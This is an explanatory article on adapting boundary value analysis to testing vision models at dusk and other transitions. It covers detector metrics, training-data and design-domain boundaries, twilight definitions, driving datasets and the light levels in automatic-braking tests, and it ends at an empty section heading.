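# Boundary value analysis for machine learning: testing vision models at dusk, dawn and other transitions

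## Boundary value analysis and trained vision models

Boundary value analysis is a technique for choosing software tests. A tester divides a program's possible inputs into ranges whose values the program should treat alike, then tests the edges of those ranges, on the theory that a programmer who gets a range slightly wrong will get it wrong there. The technique was developed for programs with rules written by people. A vision model, such as the part of a driver-assistance system that finds pedestrians in camera images, has no such rules because it learns its behaviour from example images. It still has to work through gradual transitions such as nightfall. Since neither the fading light nor the model has a sharp boundary, a tester has to work out how much of the technique still applies.

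### A rule with written limits

A program might accept applicants aged 18 to 65, in whole years, and reject everyone else. Its inputs fall into three partitions, which are sets of inputs that the tester expects the program to handle the same way: 0 to 17 (too young), 18 to 65 (accepted) and 66 upwards (too old). The boundary values are the inputs at the edges of these partitions: 0, 17, 18, 65 and 66. The last partition has only one boundary value because it has no upper limit.

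Hamburg and Roman, in *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus*, set out two versions of the technique as the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certifies testers, teaches it. In the two-value version the tester runs each boundary value and its nearest neighbour in the adjoining partition. In the three-value version the tester runs each boundary value and the neighbours on both sides, whichever partition they belong to. For the age rule this gives:

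| Boundary value | Two-value tests | Three-value tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 1 |
| 17 | 17, 18 | 16, 17, 18 |
| 18 | 17, 18 | 17, 18, 19 |
| 65 | 65, 66 | 64, 65, 66 |
| 66 | 65, 66 | 65, 66, 67 |
| All, without repeats | 0, 17, 18, 65, 66 | 0, 1, 16, 17, 18, 19, 64, 65, 66, 67 |

There is no test at −1 because an age cannot be negative. Each test also needs an expected result, which is the output a correct program would give. Under the specification, the program should accept 18, 19, 64 and 65 and reject the other six values. Coverage is the share of the listed values that the tester has run, so testing only 17, 18, 65 and 66 gives 80% two-value coverage.

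Suppose the programmer writes "age greater than 18" where the specification calls for "greater than or equal to 18". The program wrongly rejects 18-year-olds but is otherwise correct, so a test at 18 exposes the fault, while a test at any of the other 47 accepted ages passes. A tester who picked one accepted age at random would have one chance in 48 of finding the fault. *Boundary-Value Analysis*, a chapter of teaching notes, calls this kind of mistake a "boundary shift". It also gives a reason to prefer testing at the edge even when the tester has no particular mistake in mind: a test there can reveal a wrong calculation as well as a shifted boundary, while a test far from the edge can reveal only the wrong calculation.

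The three-value version exists because testing only the two values on either side of a limit misses some mistakes. If the programmer writes "age equals 18" for the lower limit, the program correctly rejects 17 and accepts 18, so tests at that limit reveal the mistake only if they include 19. Hamburg and Roman worked through ten wrong conditions of this sort for the minimum length of a login name and found that the two values next to the limit caught eight. That count covers only one limit, though. The full two-value list for the age rule also contains 65, which the faulty program would reject, so the mistake would be found without testing 19. Similarly, the tests at lengths 0 and 15 in their login field catch the remaining two. The extra values matter most where a rule has a single limit, with no tests at another boundary to reveal the mistake.

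Boundary value analysis requires inputs that, like ages, have an order and come in steps. The order must be such that everything between two members of a partition also belongs to it. For a continuous quantity, the tester has to choose a precision, and the choice limits what the test can find. In an example from the teaching notes, a program with its limit at 10.0000000001 instead of 10.0 passes tests at 10.0 and 10.001. In general, a test just outside a limit misses any outward shift smaller than the test's distance from that limit. Where the behaviour depends on several variables together, Hamburg and Roman regard the basic technique as not readily applicable and point to an extension of it, domain analysis.

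They also discuss a case in which the output changes smoothly across the boundary. A bank charges a fee of 1% on each trade, rounded to the nearest cent, with a minimum of €1. The nominal boundary is €100, but trades of €99.99, €100.00, €100.01 and €100.02 all incur a fee of €1.00 under either rule, so tests at those amounts cannot show which rule the program applied. They propose a third partition, from €99.50 to €100.49, where both rules give the same fee, and move the tests just outside it, to €99.49 and €100.50. A program that wrongly keeps the flat fee up to €101 passes all four of the original tests but fails at €100.50.

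### A model without written limits

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". An object detector also locates objects, returning a set of rectangles, usually called bounding boxes, each with a label ("pedestrian", "car") and a confidence score. Both are usually neural networks, and both learn their behaviour from labelled images.

The *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026) describes how a neural network processes an image and how it is trained. The image's pixel values enter the first layer. Each artificial neuron in the next layer multiplies the incoming values by its own weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear formula. The layer after that does the same with the outputs. The last layer gives the answer, for example a number for how likely it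 is that the image shows a cat. At first the weights are small random numbers and the answers are useless. The training program compares each answer with the label a person gave the image, computes the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. It goes through the whole collection many times, until the answers are good enough.

Detectors are trained the same way, but with richer labels. People draw a box around every object of interest and name the object, and training reduces an error that depends on both wrong names and badly placed boxes.

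This procedure never produces a line of the form "if it is dark, then". The finished model runs the same calculation on an image from noon as on one from midnight. Any night images in the collection shape the weights just as day images do. A tester therefore cannot find the place in the model where day ends, the way a reviewer could find "greater than 18" in the age program. Nobody chose a light level at which the behaviour should change, so there is no threshold to mistype. Testing at dusk therefore needs a different justification from the classic one for testing at 18.

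The conditions on the inputs cause trouble too. An image is a grid of perhaps millions of numbers, with no natural order from smallest to largest. What can be put in order is something about the circumstances in which the camera recorded it, such as the amount of light. That quantity is continuous, it changes without a visible step, and it is only one of many that affect the picture, so it resembles the bank fee more than the age limit. (A complete system also contains ordinary code. If a line of that code switches on the headlights below some light reading, the technique applies to that line unchanged.)

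### Scoring a detector

Developers evaluate a trained model on a test set of labelled images that they did not use to train or adjust it. A model can fit its training images closely and still do badly on new ones, so its score on the training images is weak evidence of how well it works.

The expected result for a test image is its label or, for a detector, all the boxes that people drew on it. Researchers call this the ground truth, though the term overstates its reliability. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a specification on testing AI systems from two international standards bodies, notes under its definition of the term that such a label need not match the real world. For example, a person labelling a murky photograph can, like the model, miss a pedestrian.

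A predicted box almost never matches the true one exactly, so the scoring program needs a rule for when the two are close enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000, an overlap of 0.6. With an error of 20 pixels, the overlap drops to 0.33. Many evaluations count a prediction as correct if the overlap is at least 0.5, so the pedestrian counts as found with the 10-pixel error but missed with the 20-pixel error.

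Once the scoring program has matched the boxes, it computes two ratios. Recall is the share of the objects present that the detector found. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. If the test set contains 100 pedestrians and the detector draws 90 boxes, of which 80 match a pedestrian, recall is 80% and precision is 89%. The 20 missed pedestrians lower recall, and the 10 boxes around bins or shadows lower precision. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, works for classifiers but not for detectors, because nobody can count the places where a detector correctly drew no box.

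Each box carries a confidence score, and the developer decides how low a score to accept. Lowering this threshold lets in more boxes, which can raise recall but never lower it, and usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off in one number between 0 and 1. The scoring program ranks all the boxes from most to least confident and records the precision each time it reaches another real object. For example, if there are four pedestrians and five boxes that are, in order of confidence, right, right, wrong, right and wrong, precision is 1 at the first pedestrian, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The detector misses the fourth pedestrian, which counts as 0, so the average is 0.69. Benchmarks differ in the details (some smooth the curve, and some repeat the calculation with stricter overlap requirements and average the results), so figures from different benchmarks are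 not directly comparable.

A score over a whole test set can hide a failure on a small part of it. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, 20 of them photographed at dusk, and a detector finds 90% of the others but none of those 20. Its recall is 88.2%, close to the 90% it would score if it did equally well at dusk. A test set made up mostly of noon photographs can miss failures at dusk, just as a test at age 40 can miss an error at an age limit.

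A single photograph taken at dusk shows only what the detector does with that photograph, whereas a single test at 18 shows what the age program does with 18-year-olds in general. A different coat or a passing headlight may change the detector's answer. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues make the same point about a model that labels a cat as a dog. One such error cannot show how good the model is overall, so they want test suites large enough for statistical conclusions.

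### What current guidance contains

The standards bodies were slow to connect boundary value analysis with AI. ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering* (2020), a technical report of guidelines for testing AI-based systems, has a chapter on black-box testing, in which the tester looks only at inputs and outputs. The chapter has five sections, on combinatorial testing, back-to-back testing, A/B testing, metamorphic testing and exploratory testing. It has none on boundary value analysis, although that is a standard black-box technique. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering* (2021), the general standard on software test techniques, gives boundary value analysis its own clause and coverage measure.

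The introduction to the ISO/IEC specification of November 2025 states that testers can use the techniques of the general standard on AI systems and their components. The specification's definition of a test design technique gives boundary value analysis as an example, along with equivalence partitioning, which takes one test from anywhere in each partition. A clause of about a page covers common test design techniques. The specification also makes model testing a separate level from testing the code beneath the model. Listing boundary value analysis does not define the partitions of a camera's output, which a tester needs before applying the technique.

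ISTQB's AI testing syllabus, which Dussa-Zieger and colleagues revised in April 2026, is the more practical document, but it barely mentions boundary value analysis. Students practise exploratory testing on a large language model by asking it to write two-value and three-value test cases and checking the output. A passage on adapting pretrained models mentions the technique as a skill that such a language model could acquire, and an appendix uses it in a sample learning objective. In each case, a person or a language model applies the technique to conventional requirements. The chapter on testing models covers adversarial, metamorphic and drift testing, among others, and the final chapter covers development tools and deployment. Neither chapter describes placing tests at the edges of a partition. The syllabus does include "neuron boundary coverage", but this measures how many neurons produce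 values outside the range they showed in training, which is different from boundary value analysis.

A few passages come closer. One sample acceptance criterion gives an engine management system 20 seconds to adapt after it crosses a set altitude, which is a requirement about crossing a boundary in the operating conditions. Another passage tells testers to keep the lighting level constant during a test so that the results are repeatable. The closest passage is in the chapter on data, where testers check that a dataset adequately covers typical scenarios and "edge/boundary cases". The syllabus refers them to domain experts, data from existing systems and trusted benchmark datasets to identify the critical edge cases.

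## Four kinds of boundary in a vision system

The ISTQB syllabus directs testers to look for "edge/boundary cases" but does not specify what kind of boundary. This hardly matters for a correct program that accepts applicants aged 18 to 65, because the tester's partition, the specified age range and the accepted inputs all start at 18. In a vision system these three boundaries fall in different places, and the edge of the training data is a fourth.

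### Four boundaries on one road

The condition boundary separates two partitions of the conditions in which a camera records images, such as day and night. A tester chooses where to draw it, usually before running the model.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a trained model's output changes, for example from detecting a pedestrian to detecting none. It depends on the model's weights and the lowest confidence score the developer accepts, so retraining the model or changing that threshold moves it. Because nobody specifies the boundary directly, a tester normally has to run the model to find it.

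The edge of the training data separates inputs that resemble the training images from those that do not. Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts*, point out that the training data specify the expected behaviour for only some of the possible inputs, and that nobody can fully assure the behaviour on the rest. The edge is irregular, because a collection may hold thousands of pictures of dark roads but none with a child on the road.

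The edge of the operational design domain is the limit of the conditions in which the specification requires the system to work. Of the four boundaries, it is the most like the limit in the age rule, because it is written down. Jöckel and colleagues use a more general term, "target application scope", for the context and conditions in which a learned component is considered applicable, and they expect the test set to represent that scope.

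A graph of a single evening can hold all four. A pedestrian stands on a country road without lamps, a fixed camera photographs her as night falls, and a detector scores each picture. The horizontal axis gives the illuminance (the light falling on the road, in lux), from bright on the left to dark on the right. The vertical axis gives the detector's confidence that a pedestrian is there, from 0 to 1. The curve starts near the top left and sinks towards the bottom right, and a horizontal line at 0.5 marks the lowest score the developer accepts. With invented numbers, the boundaries might fall like this:

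| Illuminance | What lies there | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lux | Condition boundary: the tester's line between day and night | 0.93 |
| 20 lux | Edge of the training data: the darkest training image with a pedestrian | 0.80 |
| 5 lux | Decision boundary: the score falls to the threshold | 0.50 |
| 1 lux | Edge of the operational design domain | 0.25 |

A tester who takes one picture just above 100 lux and one just below it gets a score of about 0.93 both times, and both tests pass. Between 20 and 5 lux the detector still finds the pedestrian, although no training image showed one in so little light. It starts to miss her at 5 lux, well inside the night partition. The specification requires detection down to 1 lux, so the failure between 5 and 1 lux is the fault a tester most wants to find. Below 1 lux the detector still misses her, but the specification does not require detection there.

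The order could easily be different. With darker training images, the curve might not reach 0.5 until the light fell below 1 lux, and then no test of this scene inside the domain would find a failure. A pedestrian in a dark coat would have a different curve, which might cross the threshold at 12 lux, but the tester's line and the specified limit would not move. The graph is one slice through a space with one dimension for each pixel value in the image. The decision boundary is a surface in that space, so it has no single light level.

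The age program's right answer changes at 18, so tests at 17 and 18 check that its output changes too. A test at nightfall, a condition boundary, instead checks that the output stays the same, because the pedestrian is there on both sides of the boundary.

### Boundary values, edge cases and corner cases

People who test AI have several other names for awkward inputs and often use them interchangeably. Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, use "edge case" for an issue that engineers had not considered and that turns up once vehicles have driven enough miles. *Corner cases in machine learning processes* defines a "corner case" by the model's behaviour rather than by how odd the picture looks to a person. Its example is a classifier that separates two traffic signs, a speed limit of 30 and a ban on passing. The corner cases needed for a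 critical application are those that make the model behave incorrectly.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to change the model's answer without changing the correct one. An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data the model learned from, so it lies beyond the edge of that data.

For each term, the table gives an image that fits only that term. All five images involve the same imaginary detector, trained on ordinary street photographs taken by day, at dusk and at night.

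| Term | What earns an input the name | An image that fits only this term |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary value | It lies at the edge of a partition, or is the nearest input on the other side | An ordinary street at the light level where the tester separates day from night. The detector finds the pedestrian, and the training set has plenty of similar pictures. |
| Edge case | Nobody thought of the situation when writing the requirements | At noon a man kneels in the road to pick up spilled oranges. The detector finds him, because some training images happen to show people kneeling. |
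| Corner case | The model gets an unaltered recording wrong | At noon a woman in an ordinary coat crosses an ordinary street, and the detector misses her. |
| Adversarial example | Someone calculated a small change that alters the model's answer | A noon photograph in which the detector found the pedestrian until an attacker shifted the pixel values by amounts too small to see. |
| Out-of-distribution input | It is unlike the training data | A noon street through a fisheye lens. The requirements cover such cameras, the training set has no pictures from them, and the detector finds the pedestrian anyway. |

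The terms classify inputs by different criteria (the tester's plan, the engineers' foresight, the model's output, how the image was produced, the training set), so several can apply to one image. A dusk photograph of an unlit hay cart could be a boundary value, an edge case and an out-of-distribution input, and also a corner case if the detector misses the cart. Without the word "unaltered", the definition of a corner case would also include every successful adversarial example.

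When planning tests, a tester can choose boundary values from a list of conditions, even before the model exists. Finding corner cases in this sense requires running the model, and a retrained model will have different ones.

### Partitions as beliefs

A detector may not handle all "daytime images" alike. Cheng and Yan therefore treat a partition as an expert's belief, which the next test may refute, and call this idea believed equivalence.

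The tester first chooses categories. In the simplest example, these are the time (day or night) and the vehicle in front (present or absent). Every image belongs to exactly one element of each category, so there are four partitions. An evaluation function then defines which images count as alike, here by recording whether the detector's answer agrees with the ground truth. Believed equivalence holds if any two images from the test set in the same partition get the same evaluation. It therefore holds only for the images tested so far, and it can hold even for a partition in which the detector fails every time.

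Cheng and Yan's main example is a thought experiment about a white vehicle. Experts believe that a detector will find the vehicle ahead in any sunny picture of a straight road. The detector then misses a white vehicle in one such picture, where snow covers the road. If the detector is at fault, the engineers change it until it handles the new case like the old ones. If they judge that it works as it should, the partition was too coarse and the tester has to split it. In a fuller version, with a white trailer truck in heavy snow, Cheng and Yan propose adding a category for snow and splitting the element "vehicle present" into white vehicles and vehicles of other colours. The four partitions become twelve: two times of day, three possibilities for the vehicle ahead, and snow or no snow.

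The choice between repairing the detector and splitting the partition deserves more suspicion than it gets in the paper. Missing a truck is a failure however the tester sorts the image, and a split doesn't change the detector. Cheng and Yan prove that adding a category always restores consistency, because the definition puts all the earlier images in one new element and the troublesome image in the other. Even a category that meant "the picture that went wrong" would satisfy the definition. The tester learns something from a split only if it predicts the results of further tests, which here would use white vans in snow, dark vans in snow and white vans on a dry road.

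A split also opens gaps in coverage. Fifty categories of two elements each have 2<sup>50</sup> combinations, more than a million billion, which is too many to test. Testers usually settle for covering every combination of elements from any two categories, or any three. For pairs, fifty such categories need at most 4,900 tests (1,225 pairs of categories with four combinations each). After a split, the new element may occur only in the test that prompted the split, in which case most of its pairings with elements of other categories are untested.

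Cheng and Yan put an upper bound on the number of extra tests needed to restore full coverage. Let *m* be the number of categories, *S* the largest number of elements in any of them, and *γ* the number of categories combined at a time. The bound is the number of ways to choose *γ* − 1 of the *m* categories, multiplied by *S<sup>γ</sup>*. For pairs this is *m* × *S*², or 200 extra tests for fifty categories of two elements each.

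That is a generous allowance, because one test covers many pairs at once. If the tester adds a snow category to the fifty, one extra snowy image can be enough if it differs from the failing image in every other category and such a scene can exist. This kind of coverage takes few images, but because it requires only one per pair, it provides very little information about how often a detector misses vehicles in the snow.

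Cheng and Yan automated the splitting for two small neural networks that don't take images, one for lane keeping and one for cruise control. The lane-keeping network uses six numbers, such as the car's sideways velocity and its previous steering angle, to compute a new steering angle. They sorted the new angles into five classes, from strong left to strong right. Their program started with one interval for each input and cut an interval whenever two test cases in the same partition led to different classes. It had divided sideways velocity into 28 intervals after 1,000 test cases, 39 after 40,000 and 41 after 80,000, so by the end new cases rarely led to another cut in that input.

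In that run the program always tried to cut sideways velocity first. When they reversed the order, sideways velocity was still a single interval after the first 1,000 cases, and the previous steering angle was split into 16 intervals instead of 2. Both sets of partitions fit the network's behaviour, so the position of the edges depends as much on the procedure as on the network. Because the evaluation here was the network's own answer, the cuts also roughly trace its decision boundary in straight pieces. After 10,000 cases, the partition for the cruise-control network had 307 intervals for the car's own speed, far more than any expert would list as separate driving conditions.

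Partitioning images pixel by pixel is hopeless, so a tester has to partition descriptions of the scene instead. If a detector works by day and by night but fails at dusk, the obvious refinement is to take a range of light levels out of the day and night partitions and make it a separate transition band. The tester then has two condition boundaries to test instead of one. Hamburg and Roman's bank fee example got its third partition in much the same way.

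### Hard examples

To define a condition boundary, the tester has to say which quantity to measure and where to measure it. If day is defined by the height of the sun, a car that drives through a tunnel at noon stays in the day partition throughout. If day is defined by light level, the car may cross the boundary in about a second, or 22 metres at 80 km/h, and cross back at the exit. The last image before the entrance contains both sides of the boundary, a sunlit road and a black opening, perhaps with a pedestrian in it. A light sensor on the roof would still give a single bright daytime reading for the whole image.

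A floodlit street at midnight causes the opposite problem. The sun's position puts it deep in the night partition, but the road may be as bright as an unlit road at dusk. The two images would then share a position on the horizontal axis of the evening graph but look very different. The dusk image has a pale sky and soft shadows, while the midnight image has a black sky, glaring lamps and hard shadows. There is no reason to expect the detector to score the same on both. If it finds pedestrians in one and misses them in the other, equally bright scenes are not equivalent, and it would be sensible to add a category for the light source (sky or lamps).

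Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian at dusk with a score of 0.97. The picture is a boundary value because of the light, regardless of the score. It may also be close to the decision boundary despite its high score. Jöckel and colleagues warn that small changes in the input can lead to large changes in the outcome, so a change to the image that nobody would notice might still take the score below 0.5. Conversely, a noon picture with a score of 0.51 barely clears the threshold but is far from the condition boundary, so a test plan built entirely around dusk would not include it.

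In these road scenes, the light changes while the right answer stays the same. Software that estimates age from a face, for example to control the sale of alcohol, has a boundary in the correct answer rather than in the recording conditions. On someone's eighteenth birthday, the right answer to "is this person an adult?" changes from no to yes, while the face, the room and the camera may be the same as the day before. This boundary suits the classic technique unusually well, because a birth certificate settles the expected result and a tester can recruit people aged 17 and 18, just as the age program's tester typed in those numbers.

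The system's own threshold is usually somewhere else. Under a "Challenge 25" policy the software accepts anyone whose estimated age is at least 25 and asks everyone else for further proof. The comparison with 25 is ordinary code, and a tester can check it with estimates of 24.9 and 25. The estimate itself comes from a trained model. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, an ongoing test series at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measured how often such models put young people at 25 or over. Their update of August 2025 covers 33 algorithms on photographs from immigration offices. The one with the lowest rate for 17-year-olds, idemia-002, gave these results:

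| True age | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated at 25 or over | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 5.7% | 10.2% |

For a legal limit of 18, wrong acceptances cluster near the limit, as boundary value analysis would predict. They do so because older teenagers are more likely to pass for 25, not because a programmer mistyped the limit. The rate at which people pass for 25 rises steadily from age 14 to 20 for all 33 algorithms, with no jump at 18.

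Summary figures can hide this. Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy* notes that estimating a 17-year-old's age as 20 or 14 counts as the same three-year error, although the consequences can be very different. Pooling ages hides it too. Among 14- to 17-year-olds, idemia-002 wrongly accepted 0.2% of males and 0.9% of females, compared with 1.9% of 17-year-olds alone (an average that weights both sexes and six regions of birth equally). Hanaoka and colleagues therefore want tests of working systems to include each age in realistic proportions.

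Newer algorithms make fewer of these errors. NIST updated its results on November 6, 2026, and in *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case*, Biometric Update looked for algorithms that wrongly accept fewer than 1% of underage people, for both sexes and every type of photograph. They had to stay below that limit under two policies, a legal age of 18 with a threshold of 25 and a legal age of 21 with a threshold of 28. One of the 61 algorithms, idemia-003, did so, with a highest rate of 0.8%.

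Recording conditions still matter at this boundary, even though they do not define it. In the original 2024 report, Hanaoka and colleagues ran six algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina took daily over several periods, always in nearly the same pose. The age estimates changed from one day to the next by an average of 1.6 to 2.9 years, depending on the algorithm. The researchers attribute this short-term variation to clothing, hair, room lighting and sensor noise. A 17-year-old whose estimate falls a year short of the threshold today might therefore pass tomorrow in a different room, so a test at this boundary needs several photographs of each person, taken in different light.

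## Where day ends and night begins

There is no exact moment when evening becomes night, unlike the day someone turns 18, which can be worked out from a birth certificate. Dusk is a transition whose start and end depend on whether the tester uses the height of the sun, the light on the road, the time of day or the label a person gives the picture.

### Four measures of nightfall

Astronomers define the stages of twilight by solar elevation, the sun's angle above the horizon, which is negative once the sun has set. Civil twilight lasts from sunset until the sun is 6° below the horizon, nautical twilight until 12° and astronomical twilight until 18°, when almost no sunlight is left in the sky. US aviation rules also use solar elevation, defining night as beginning when civil twilight ends. British road rules instead start the "hours of darkness" half an hour after sunset.

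The length of twilight depends on the latitude *φ* and on the sun's declination *δ*, which is its angle north or south of the equator on that date. The sun reaches elevation *h* when the Earth has turned through an angle *H* since solar noon, where

cos *H* = (sin *h* − sin *φ* sin *δ*) / (cos *φ* cos *δ*)

Each degree of *H* corresponds to four minutes. Sunset is defined as *h* = −0.83° because the air bends sunlight and the sun's upper edge disappears last. At 50° north, roughly the latitude of Frankfurt and Prague, this gives *H* = 91.3° on an equinox, when *δ* is 0. Civil twilight ends at *h* = −6°, where *H* is 99.4°. The difference is 8.1°, so civil twilight lasts 32 minutes. Nautical twilight ends 70 minutes after sunset, and astronomical twilight ends 110 minutes after it.

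The same calculation gives 21 minutes of civil twilight at the equator on that date, and 58 minutes at 60° north on the winter solstice. At 62° north in midsummer, the sun never sinks 6° below the horizon, so civil twilight lasts all night. A tester who defines dusk as "the half hour after sunset" will therefore test in different light in different places.

Solar elevation is practical because anyone can calculate it afterwards from the time and place of a recording, but it does not reflect the effects of clouds or lamps. At sunset the ground receives about 400 lux under a clear sky, about 40 under full overcast and less than 1 under the darkest storm clouds.

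A light meter on the road picks up those differences but not the direction of the light. The reading can be the same for a car driving west into a low sun and a car driving east away from it, but the first car's camera records glare and silhouettes while the second's records brightly lit objects with long shadows. At 50° north on the equinox, this problem can last for the final 100 minutes before sunset, while the sun is less than 15° above the horizon.

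Clock time is the weakest of the four. At 50° north, sunset moves from 16:02 in late December to 20:11 in late June, even on a clock set to 12:00 when the sun is highest. A rule that day ends at 18:00 would put almost two hours after sunset in the day partition in winter and more than two hours of daylight in the night partition in summer. Time zones and summer time add further shifts.

The last option is to have a person label the picture. An advantage is that the label describes the image, which is what the model receives. But cameras usually compensate for falling light with longer exposures or more amplification, so the picture can look brighter than the road did. A label like "dusk" also has no scale, so a tester can't use it to take a photograph just inside a boundary.

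### Dawn and dusk in driving datasets

Most of the evidence on road scenes relies on human labels. *BDD100K* (2018) introduced a collection of 100,000 driving videos with one labelled image from each. Every image has one of three time-of-day tags: daytime, night or dawn/dusk. The collection has about equal numbers of daytime and night-time videos.

Dawn and dusk images make up a small share of these datasets. Counts in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) add up to 5,027 dawn or dusk images in the training set of about 70,000 (7%) and 778 in the validation set of 10,000 (8%). The proportion is similar in the Waymo Open Dataset, which Tu et al. (2024), in *DriveDiTFit*, report as 81.0% day, 9.9% night and 9.1% dawn or dusk. They list no dawn or dusk share for nuScenes (88.4% day, 11.6% night) or KITTI (all day).

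Morning and evening civil twilight together make up 4.5% of 24 hours at 50° north on an equinox, so 7% to 9% is not a low share. Images become scarce when a tester combines dusk with another condition, such as rain or fog. BDD100K has 328 training images and 55 validation images of rain at dawn or dusk. For fog, it has 15 training images and one validation image, and one image is too few to estimate a detector's recall in foggy dusk.

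Counting images can also overstate the variety, because successive frames of one scene show much the same street and people in nearly the same light. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which introduced the Waymo dataset, describes 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each. If the 9.1% applies to scenes, about 105 of them show dawn or dusk, for a total of about 35 minutes of driving.

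The labels contain mistakes as well. *Cross-Domain Car Detection Using Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2019) used BDD100K to study the change from day to night and found day images labelled as night and vice versa, so the researchers had to check the images by eye. They kept only day and night images, and the 2026 study also left out dawn and dusk. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark that tests models on data unlike their training data, sorted the same images into "daytime" and "non daytime", which puts dusk and midnight in one group. These choices are reasonable for comparing day with night, but the results can't show what happens in between.

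### Illumination in design-domain standards

Engineers who define an operational design domain need firmer categories than an annotator's impression. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, bases its categories on illuminance. Daytime is above 2,000 lux, night is below 1 lux, and everything between is a "low-ambient lighting condition". The taxonomy also covers most of what a single light reading misses by including the sun's elevation, its position relative to the vehicle (in front, behind, left or right), cloud cover, and artificial light such as street lamps and oncoming headlights.

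However, the middle category's upper limit is 2,000 times its lower one, a span of about eleven halvings of the light. The category includes a clear sunset, an overcast sunset, many lamp-lit streets at midnight and a noon thunderstorm dark enough to bring the light below 200 lux. In Cheng and Yan's terms, treating all of these as one partition would be a bold belief. "Daytime" in this taxonomy also ends before sunset, since even a clear sunset gives only about 400 lux.

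An example in the document's annex leaves out low-ambient light, the condition between day and night. It gives the permitted illumination for a trial of automated vehicles at London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park as "day, night, cloudiness, artificial illumination". "Night" may have been meant to include low-ambient light, since the taxonomy puts both under one heading, but a tester who took the list literally would not test at dusk.

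The 2020 taxonomy contributed to an international standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), which also lists illumination as an attribute of a design domain. BSI has since withdrawn its specification and turned the document into *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), a guide to the international standard.

### Driving only by day

Some systems avoid the problem by not operating at night. The 2023 California permit for Drive Pilot, a Mercedes-Benz system that drives the car in slow motorway traffic, allowed it to operate only in daylight and at no more than 40 miles per hour. When its permitted conditions end, the system prompts the driver to take over, and it stops the car if the driver does not respond.

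According to BSI, a vehicle about to leave its design domain can ask the driver to take over, switch to a reduced mode of operation, or come to a safe stop without waiting for a driver. A request to the driver has to come early enough for someone to act on it. This is simple for sunset, because the system can look up the time. Storm clouds arrive with less warning, and under broken cloud the light may cross a limit of 2,000 lux several times in a few minutes. A sensible design would probably use two limits, for instance switching off below 2,000 lux and becoming available again only above 3,000, so that the driver doesn't have to take the wheel at every cloud.

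Such limits are ordinary code, so a tester can check them just like the limits in the age program. The BSI document sets daytime at more than 2,000 lux, while the US braking standard accepts 2,000 lux or more as daylight. The difference doesn't matter for a photograph, whichever outdoor light meter is used, but a program that compares a sensor reading with the limit has to either count exactly 2,000 lux as daytime or exclude it.

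### The light levels in braking tests

Automatic emergency braking detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver has not. The US standard for these systems, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, sets the light level for official tests at 2,000 lux or more for daylight and 0.2 lux or less for darkness (eCFR, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*). These readings exclude light from the tested vehicle's headlamps.

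The standard has no tests between 0.2 and 2,000 lux, a 10,000-fold range. This gap includes all of civil twilight under a clear sky and most streets with working lamps. A full moon in a clear sky can give about 0.25 lux, slightly too much for a dark test, although the standard permits testing under any phase of the moon. The braking requirement itself may have the same gap. The standard requires the brakes to work "under the conditions specified in S6", the section that sets the two light levels, so on a literal reading it requires nothing at 100 lux.

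The gap is wider still for vehicles ahead, because the standard tests braking for them only in daylight. Yet only about 51% of fatal rear-end crashes happen in daylight, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's 2024 rule adopting the standard, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. The agency included pedestrian tests in the dark as well as in daylight because 77% of pedestrian deaths occur in dark conditions, but that figure doesn't separate deaths at dusk from deaths at midnight.

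The daylight tests also exclude many low-sun conditions. A tester may not drive towards or away from the sun when it is less than 15° above the horizon and within 25° of the car's direction. This makes results easier to repeat, but it also removes the situation in which a driver or a camera is most likely to be dazzled.

The current deadline for carmakers to meet the standard is September 1, 2029. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving it to September 1, 2031 for major manufacturers. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which current systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. A carmakers' association has sued to block the standard, but the court paused the case in February 2025 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). NHTSA has also asked for comments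 on technical changes, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, so the test conditions could still change.

Regulators elsewhere are paying more attention to darkness. The international counterpart for cars and light vans is UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020). In September 2025 Germany suggested work on braking for pedestrians at night (UNECE, *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations*, 2025). The responsible UN working party has since approved a proposal from Germany and Japan for a group to revise the regulation. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, devotes an annex of its *AEB LSS VRU Test Protocol* to low ambient light. Its newer *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) adds glare to the conditions under which laboratories check a manufacturer's claims.

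### One moment under eight definitions

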